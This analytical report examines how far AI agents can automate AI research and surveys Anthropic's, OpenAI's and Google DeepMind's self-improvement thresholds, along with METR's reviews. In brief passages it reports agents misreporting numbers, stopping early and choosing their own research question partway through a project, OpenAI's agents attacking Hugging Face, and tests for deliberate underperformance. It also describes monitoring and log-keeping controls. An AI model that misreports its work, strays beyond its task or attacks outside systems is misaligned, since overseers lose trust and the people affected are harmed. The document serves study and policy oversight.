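The column on stopping is less reassuring than the first two. In the study of ten faults, one copy of Claude decided which of the other copies' methods could run. People wrote that copy's rules but did not approve each experiment.

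### Does automatic scoring explain the difference?

Kirgis and colleagues think agents do well when a program can check the result. A score lets an agent see quickly whether a change helped, so it can try 150 methods and keep the best. Developers can also train models on many such tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces automatically scored problems for this training.

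A comparison of two studies published in the same month supports this explanation well. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that beat the human ideas on seven faults and the agents whose papers the original researchers rejected, so the different results must come from something other than the model, possibly the task.

The shadow agents also had scores, but those scores didn't reflect small improvements in the work. Their AI reviewers kept rejecting drafts, and the human reviews suggest they were right to. An agent can't tell from fifteen rejections in a row which change to keep. When the reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

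Some weaknesses persist even when success is measured by a number. Kirgis and colleagues note that on PostTrainBench, which has such a measure, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. The shadow agents also stopped early, so this habit must have some cause other than the lack of a numerical score.

The tests also set different standards. The shadow agents had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, on questions that had taken the original researchers months. The agents in Anthropic's studies had to beat the results of a week of tuning or a few hours of thought. No human team attempted the shadow agents' questions under the same limits of six days and $3,000 of credits, and a good team might also have failed.

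Another benchmark tests execution separately from the choice of direction. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents problems in the computational and physical sciences, with a direction and criteria set by a scientist who wrote an earlier paper. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the results, reports that none of the 135 submissions from nine agents passed all three stages of grading. Only 21 passed the first stage, which covers basic honesty, such as whether the reported numbers match the recorded output. The problems weren't in AI research and an AI model did the grading, but the results suggest that an agent can go wrong in many ways even after a scientist has chosen the direction.

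Part of the explanation may also be what researchers can measure. Success is easiest to prove on tasks that a program can score, so proven successes will be concentrated there. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some research tasks are so hard to supervise that both people and agents will miss serious errors. On such tasks, no one might be sure whether an agent had succeeded.

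Automatic scoring probably explains a good part of the gap, but these studies differ in too many other ways to say how much. A clean test would give the same agents the same question with and without a score, and none of these studies did that.

### How firm the boundary is

Agents can already choose research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own topics and wrote five papers. Two other AI models reviewed the papers and gave them good marks for correctness but low marks for novelty and for how widely the findings applied. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a much larger trial, where 936 agents worked for twelve weeks on topics people had set. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but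 had few new ideas.

So the difference between running experiments and choosing them is currently one of quality, which can improve. The next-step scores rose by 13 points in about five months. A treaty line based on agents being unable to direct research would rest on an assumption that is already only partly true.

An agent can also start choosing its own question partway through a project. The agent that people had asked to design an alarm ended up trying to prove that no alarm could work, a question it had chosen itself. The papers on *Into the Unknown* describe its tasks differently. The benchmark's own paper states that a scientist supplies the direction, while *Beyond fabrication* states that the agent must formulate one. Both descriptions could be accurate if the scientist names a general direction and the agent works out what to do with it.

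Anthropic's two studies differ on whether human direction helps. Wen and colleagues found that their nine agents did much better when each began with a different broad direction, because otherwise they converged on a few popular ideas. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a specific idea written by a researcher and found no improvement over runs in which the agents chose their own approach. Variety may explain most of the improvement in the first study, since each agent started in a different direction. If the second result holds up, a laboratory would lose little by letting AI choose the method, and would have less reason to keep people involved in that choice.

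### What an inspector could learn from the records

In the study of ten faults, the runs with a human idea differed from those without one only in their starting instructions. An inspector could sort the runs using those instructions, but not using the scores, because the two groups did about equally well. To know who set a project's direction, the inspector would need a record from its beginning, and the laboratory would have to keep it.

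Chen and colleagues show what a good record could look like. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and the system locked that text before any results came in. A monitor approved the exact code, and any edit required a new approval. Wen and colleagues kept their important logs outside the agents' workspace so that an agent couldn't delete them by accident. In the trial Maier describes, the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Methods like these would let an inspector confirm which experiments ran and what the results were.

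Session logs don't establish who came up with a research question. A researcher could ask Claude for twenty research questions, pick the first and type it into a new session, and the new session's log would show a question set by a person.

An inspector would also have to read far enough into the logs to notice when a project had changed course. The shadow-evaluation team spent over a hundred hours analysing its agents' logs, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology. The study had five runs, including the pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, so each run took around twenty hours to analyse. At that rate, a laboratory with a thousand such projects a year would require 20,000 hours of analysis, or about eleven inspectors working full time. AI could do some of the reading if both governments trusted the same model.

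After all that reading, Kirgis and colleagues still disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity, shown poor judgement or become locked into their first conclusions, even though the logs were complete and nobody had a reason to hide anything. Inspectors deciding whether a person had really directed a project would face a similar question of interpretation, but their records would come from a company that wanted a particular answer.

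## How faster coding becomes, or fails to become, faster research

An inspector could know exactly which projects AI had directed and still not know how fast the laboratory was improving its models. People who fear an abrupt change are worried about speed, so a limit on automation helps them only to the extent that more automation means faster progress. Simple arithmetic relates automation to speed, but it depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

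### Four meanings of "twice as fast"

If AI makes work on the attention project "twice as fast", that could mean that each researcher's output doubles, that the project takes half as many weeks, that algorithms improve at twice the rate, or that AI as a whole improves at twice the rate.

A researcher's output can double without any one project finishing much sooner. Suppose a project takes twelve weeks, with two spent writing code and ten spent waiting for chips, training models and studying the results. AI that halves the coding time shortens the project to eleven weeks. The researcher could still double her output by running a second project while the first one trains.

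More output doesn't guarantee better algorithms either. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. A measure of output would count the fixes as four years of work, but they probably did little for the design of the next model.

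Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. Overall progress also depends on how much compute companies add. Suppose a company's algorithms become twice as efficient every year and its training compute also doubles every year, for a total of two doublings a year. If AI then makes algorithmic progress twice as fast, the total rises to three doublings a year, which is only 1.5 times the old rate.

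The actual contributions of compute and algorithms to AI progress aren't exactly equal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. One estimate for algorithms is a threefold gain each year in the first and largest stage of training, and another is a tenfold gain across all stages. With those figures, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would make overall progress 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast if compute kept growing at the same rate.

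### The steps that stay slow

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a fixed piece of work when only some of its steps get faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps AI speeds up, s is how many times faster those steps become, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If coding takes 40% of the original time and becomes ten times faster, the job takes 64% of the original time, 60% for everything else and 4% for coding, so S is 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

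| Share of the work AI speeds up | Those steps become | The whole job becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 times faster | 1.56 times faster |
| 40% | free and instant | 1.67 times faster |
| 90% | 10 times faster | 5.3 times faster |
| 90% | free and instant | 10 times faster |
| 99% | free and instant | 100 times faster |

Once coding is ten times faster, making it faster still barely speeds up research, and further gains have to come from automating other tasks. Close to full automation, small differences in the share of work automated have large effects. Going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, so a few tasks that look minor on a list could determine which of those speeds a laboratory reaches.

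Human code review is now the constraint on programming at Anthropic, and it limits how much AI can speed up the work. Suppose a code change used to take six hours to write and two hours to check. If AI writes it instantly, the change still takes two hours, so the speedup is at most fourfold. It would be smaller if people need longer to check code they didn't write.

One remedy is to automate the checking too, and at Anthropic, Claude now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. That is useful, but people still have good reason to review the code themselves. A second bottleneck is that Anthropic's staff now produce many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

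Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software development, where AI increased coding activity far more than it increased releases. Releasing a program isn't the same as improving an AI model, so the finding applies to AI research only by analogy. Still, it is a good reason not to judge a laboratory's research speed by how much code it produces.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the team keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions, which it probably wouldn't. If writing code took almost no time, the attention team might build ten patterns instead of debating which was best. The gain could then be larger than the formula predicts, though the ten versions would also need ten times as many test runs.

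How much AI speeds up research also depends on how the AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more AI research, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. In Amdahl's formula, efficiency roughly raises s and capability raises p. Once AI does its part of the work almost instantly, running more copies of it speeds up research very little, but a more capable model that takes over one more human task could speed it up a lot.

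### Chips as a second input

The discussion so far has assumed that waiting for experiments takes a fixed amount of time. In practice, researchers can substitute thought for computing power, for instance by running five careful experiments instead of fifty careless ones. How far this substitution can go determines whether a shortage of chips would hold back a huge supply of AI labour.

Economists describe such trades with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply it to AI laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*:

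F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.5 simplifies the formula to 2KL/(K+L). With K fixed, ten times the labour then gives 1.82 times the research, and no amount of labour can more than double it. With an elasticity of 1, research grows with the square root of labour, without a ceiling.

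| Labour multiplied by | Research, σ = 0.5 | Research, σ = 1 | Research, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| unlimited | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

In the first row, doubling the labour gives nearly the same result in all three columns, so a company could carefully measure its early gains from AI and still not know which column applied to it.

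Any elasticity below 1 produces a ceiling, but it may be too high to matter. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. It is therefore much easier to show that compute will eventually limit research than to show that it will do so soon.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies spend their money. Chips became far cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can easily replace people. Using 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling.

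Another version of the estimate changes one assumption. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models, so experiments get more expensive as the models grow. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

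So the same records are consistent with either easy substitution or none, and they are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. They also had to count product and operations staff as researchers and estimate many salaries from job adverts and similar sources. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which describes their findings as inconclusive in its paper.

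The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. The attention team tested its idea on small models. If the tendency to miss isolated facts appeared only at full size, small tests would never reveal it, and no amount of skilled AI labour would remove the need for expensive full-size tests.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, addresses the compute objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* He quotes Epoch AI's argument that, if experiments and insight complement each other, software progress could accelerate only until compute ran short. Epoch based this partly on other industries, where inputs commonly complement each other, and conceded that nobody had a good estimate of how much they do in AI research.

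*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson also co-wrote, lists several ways around a shortage of chips. Researchers could get better at predicting large models from small tests, make experiments more efficient, switch to methods that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments. Nobody has yet shown how much these would help. More efficient experiments may help less than they seem to, because the same efficiency also lets a company train more powerful models, which then need larger experiments.

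There is also reason to doubt the very low elasticities. The formula treats labour and chips symmetrically, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited chips would only double a fixed staff's progress. Fitted to a laboratory of ten years ago, the formula would imply that today's vast supply of chips could at most have doubled that laboratory's progress, which seems too low. The elasticity may well differ between small changes and enormous ones, in which case estimates from the past decade would be a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour.

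Cunningham and colleagues suggest gathering better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though they admit this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Progress that speeds itself up

The gains so far are one-off, in that a given amount of automation multiplies the speed by a fixed factor. The pace would keep rising only if each improvement sped up the next.

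Cunningham and colleagues ask when an acceleration in AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep improving faster even if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. They avoid the disputed term "recursive self-improvement." To answer the question, they multiply three numbers: how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, and how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1, because each improvement then leads to a larger one.

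With a product of 0.5, a 10% improvement would lead to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. With a product of 1.2, the same 10% would lead to a further 12%, then 14.4%, and the gains would keep growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a similar quantity a reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects.

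To estimate the product, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort in turn. They put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity per point.

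The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's researchers have since reported a fourfold gain in output, or about 9% per point. At 15% per point, their output would have grown more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

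That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures people's output, which is only one part of research, so the true gain per point could be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were growing. If the last six points took researchers from 1.5 times their old output to four times, the recent gain would be about 18% per point, above the threshold.

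The estimate of algorithmic progress matters just as much. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate the team cites, while research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% gain would exceed. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold, the company is getting less progress for each unit of effort, and the threshold should be higher.

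In a METR (2026) research note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which figures laboratories would need to disclose, since few are public.

Even an acceleration that meets the condition could be brief. If the code running on the chips already reaches half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts. They also think that AI progress could accelerate in areas where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, well before it does elsewhere.

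Another limit is the time needed to build each generation of AI. In many economic models, capability reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this can't happen unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero. If each generation were twice as capable as the last and always took three months to build, capability would grow sixteenfold a year, but the growth rate would not rise. If each generation improved on the last by a larger multiple than the one before, capability could outpace any exponential and still never reach infinity.

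AI progress can be worrying without becoming infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to become infinite. His argument matters because training runs can take three months or more, and AI that writes code instantly doesn't shorten them by itself. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving one model instead of training each successor from scratch. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention that possibility but say it is unclear how far it can go.

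### If AI did all the research

Chan, Winter and colleagues look further ahead, to a point where AI does all AI research. The group includes the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They list the frictions that could hold progress back: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time.

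The most evidence is on diminishing returns. The central quantity, r, is roughly how many times software quality doubles each time research labour doubles. With full automation, software that is twice as good does about twice as much research, so r alone determines whether progress speeds up (r above 1), continues at a steady pace (r equal to 1) or fades (r below 1).

An earlier study by Ho and Whitfill of three areas of AI research estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues average those results and start from a recent estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. On these assumptions, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If r were exactly 1, the pace would stay constant and nine doublings would take more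 than 40 months.

For two of the three areas, the range of plausible values for r extends well below 1, so this evidence doesn't rule out a fizzle. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which could make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour.

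The 17-month figure also assumes that compute and data never run short. Whitfill and Wu find that if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, software can take off only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describe the evidence on compute as mixed, and ask governments to collect the missing data.

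Participants at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed mostly about the tasks AI hasn't yet automated. Those who expected an explosion thought that a small productivity boost of perhaps 20% would help automate further tasks, which would raise the boost to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. In terms of Amdahl's law, they expected p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, to keep rising until it reached 100%.

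The other group suspected that AI had taken over the easy tasks first, since these are unusually simple to describe and check. If so, progress on them would lead to the next bottleneck.

The workshop was in July 2025, before most of the growth in AI-written code. That growth has not resolved the dispute, because both groups could have expected coding, which is easier to check than most research, to be automated first. Progress on choosing research questions would be more informative. A small productivity boost fits either view, just as doubling the labour gave nearly the same result at every elasticity.

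Participants also disagreed about the effects outside the laboratory. Some thought an AI able to do all of AI research would be good at nearly everything. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data for each field, so research would accelerate inside a company before the effects reached the rest of the world. Governments might be able to use that time if they knew the acceleration had begun.

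### One degree, several speeds

Suppose a treaty forbade AI from doing 90% or more of the human work in AI research, and a laboratory reached exactly 90%. If AI does its share instantly and people still choose the direction, then by Amdahl's law the laboratory gets ten times as much research labour from the same staff.

With the elasticities in the table, that tenfold increase in labour produces 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times as much research. If algorithms improve in proportion to research and account for half of overall AI progress, and compute grows as before, overall progress is 1.4, 2.1 or 2.7 times as fast. These figures exclude feedback from better AI to faster research. If that feedback loop sustained itself, progress would accelerate further, even from the lowest of these rates.

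Two laboratories at this degree of automation could also progress at different speeds because one had spare chips and the other had experiments waiting for them. A ban at 90% would treat both laboratories alike. Lowering the limit to cover the faster one would also prohibit much automation that barely speeds up the slower one.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives two reasons why it would be hard to limit the speed of AI progress directly. A laboratory can pass the point where improvements start to compound before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without compounding. A speed limit could therefore catch a company that had only bought more chips and miss one whose improvements had just begun to compound. A limit on capability would not reliably solve the problem either, because in the paper's model compounding need not begin at any particular level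 of capability.

Some AI companies define safety thresholds by the speed of AI progress, and some forecasters estimate a speedup for each stage of automation. Treaty drafters could use such a number only if they specified which kind of progress it measured, over what period, and how to separate AI's contribution from that of additional chips. Otherwise, a company whose researchers produce twice as much could truthfully tell an inspector that its models were improving no faster than before.

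## Thresholds in the AI companies' own safety frameworks

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for dangerous automation at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Early in 2026, readers pointed out that this could mean either that models were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. In April the company chose the first meaning, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

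The threshold belongs to a safety framework, a document in which a company names the abilities that would make its models dangerous and the precautions it will take when a model has them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds for AI research. All three frameworks are voluntary, and the companies often revise them. They are still useful to treaty drafters because they show how AI companies themselves have described a dangerous degree of automation.

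### Anthropic: two years of progress in one

In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic named two signs of danger: AI that could do all the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company, and AI that could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In March 2025 the company split these into separate thresholds.

Anthropic measured acceleration by effective training compute, which counts both extra chips and better algorithms. The threshold was as much growth in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in one year.

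In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and changed the threshold to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that this meant progress in the overall capabilities of AI.

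Anthropic describes that change as a clarification that didn't alter the substance, but the choice of meaning mattered. In the March poll, the company's researchers had guessed that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. If the threshold had been about their productivity, and the true figure was even half their guess, Anthropic would already have reached it.

The threshold specifies a speed but not how much of the work AI does. A company could reach it with people directing every project, if AI helped them enough. It could also automate most of its research and stay below the threshold because a shortage of chips delayed its experiments.

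Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the threshold. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed the Trust's approval. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time it reaches the threshold. The company also says it remains free to pause development even where its policy doesn't require a pause.

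### OpenAI: an assistant for every researcher, then a fifth of the time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI R&D, and either of two indicators is enough to meet it. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which might appear before progress visibly speeds up. The lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

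Because this indicator lags, a laboratory could make a lot of progress before anyone could confirm that it had reached Critical. At the 2024 pace, that progress would have taken about 15 months if "several months" means three, or two and a half years if it means six.

OpenAI must tighten security around the model at the High level, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations on safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions.

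*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI certifies itself and that the framework has no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist, although models already beat people at some narrow tasks. Outside groups evaluated GPT-5.5's biological and hacking abilities and its tendency to underperform deliberately on tests, but nobody outside OpenAI evaluated self-improvement. This is a serious gap, because self-improvement is probably the category where the company has the greatest commercial interest in continuing.

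Self-improvement first became its own category in this version, from April 2025. OpenAI had previously grouped it with abilities such as surviving and self-replicating without human help, but separated them because a rapid acceleration could be hard to track. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

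OpenAI's research goals use another set of terms. The "automated research intern" it announced in September 2026 sounds more junior than the mid-career assistant in the High threshold, but job titles are little help in comparing the two. OpenAI's agents already worked about three days for every human workday, so the open question is how good their work is. The best evidence is that people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Comparing this with High requires knowing how often a good human engineer needs help during a day's work, and OpenAI has given no such figure alongside its own.

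The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is closer to Critical. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" toward it. If that researcher were superhuman, OpenAI's current framework would require the company to halt development unless suitable safeguards were ready. If it were only as good as a competent human scientist, it could meet the company's goal without meeting the leading indicator. Whether OpenAI would have to halt therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "superhuman", which the framework doesn't define.

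### Google DeepMind: acceleration and automation apart

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate thresholds for acceleration and automation, which OpenAI's Critical level combines. The acceleration threshold applies to AI that has substantially sped up AI progress compared with an earlier period. The automation threshold applies to AI that can do all the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. The first version of the framework, from 2024, set a higher threshold for full automation, at which AI ran the whole research process for a fraction of the cost of human labour.

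Separate thresholds for automation and speed make sense because AI might replace a research team without speeding up the work. People would then understand less of the research, but a threshold based only on speed would not be crossed.

The cost condition is harder to justify for a treaty. Suppose a ten-person team costs $10 million a year and AI could do its work for $50 million. The condition is reasonable for a business, which would have little reason to switch. But a government that feared losing a race might pay the $50 million, and the threshold would not apply to it. The cost of computing also depends on how a company accounts for it. A company that owns its chips could charge its researchers only for electricity or the full price an outside customer would pay, and the totals would be very different.

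| Threshold | What it compares with | Evidence that would count | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, doubling | AI progress in 2018–2024 | Past or expected progress in overall capabilities, and AI's share in it | Anthropic, with some outside review |
| OpenAI, High | OpenAI researchers in 2024 | AI's effect on their work | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical | Human research scientists, or a model generation in 2024 | A superhuman agent, or five times the speed for several months | OpenAI |
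| Google DeepMind, acceleration | An earlier pace of progress | A substantial speedup from using AI | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A human team and its cost | AI that can do the team's whole job at a similar cost | Google DeepMind |

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic's threshold has been by far the most closely scrutinized, since METR has repeatedly examined the company's claims about it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

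The objection was to the argument and was not a finding that the risk was high. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original and wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines the update anticipated. The criticism seems to have led to a revision more than to a public dispute.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, led to a sharper disagreement about the size of the speedup from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public text with what METR disclosed about the private version. In public, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's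 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that models up to mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

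Meanwhile, Anthropic's own estimates had been climbing. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on the model's abilities and risks published with its release, still reported no sustained doubling. Its estimate was at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Haiku 5.5 card put the figure at 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's separate study of acceleration at Anthropic then estimated 1.9, partly because it included stronger models that the company had not released.

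METR published that study on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not on the behaviour of the models it already had, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

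In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the other statement is about where the company's research is heading.

Basing the decision on a forecast allows precautions to begin before the danger arrives. Anthropic's 2025 wording already covered acceleration that the company "observed or projected". But forecasts are easy to dispute, because the same data can support a pessimistic forecast from a company that wants to act early and a reassuring one from a government that wants to keep going.

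That month, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help improve its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

### What it takes to measure a doubling

Anthropic's threshold requires measuring how fast AI is improving compared with the past, and how much of the difference in pace is due to AI. METR had about eleven weeks, internal data and around fifteen interviews, but both numbers remained very uncertain.

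Nobody can observe Anthropic developing the same models in the same year without Claude, so the closest substitute is an experiment in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before, and 4% less for new recruits. The uncertainty ranges for both of these later estimates included no effect.

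METR thinks the true gains could be much larger, because the second experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. If people refuse to do certain jobs without AI, the experiment has no comparison for those jobs. This problem grows as AI becomes more useful, so the comparison is likely to be weakest when the threshold is near. The Decoder reports that METR would find a trial comparing the same researchers with and without AI extremely informative, but that such a trial is hard to organise. Even a perfect trial would measure productivity, which Anthropic rejected in April as the meaning of the threshold.

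Surveys and counts of code don't reliably measure how much AI raises researchers' productivity either. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In a research note, Kwa (2026) argues from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

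Most of METR's key evidence is redacted, so the main published evidence is a set of benchmark scores, which Anthropic combines into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Given that range, the company could be clearly below the threshold or well above it.

Changing the analysis can move the figure further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports figures from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's older scores might have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check,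 so it may overstate how fast AI is improving at other tasks.

A few models strongly influence any such trend. Mythos, a big jump for Anthropic in spring 2026, could be the start of an acceleration or the result of one unusually large training run. Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single data point couldn't settle the matter. Unreleased models later made the case for acceleration much stronger, but inspectors would know that only if the company showed them the models.

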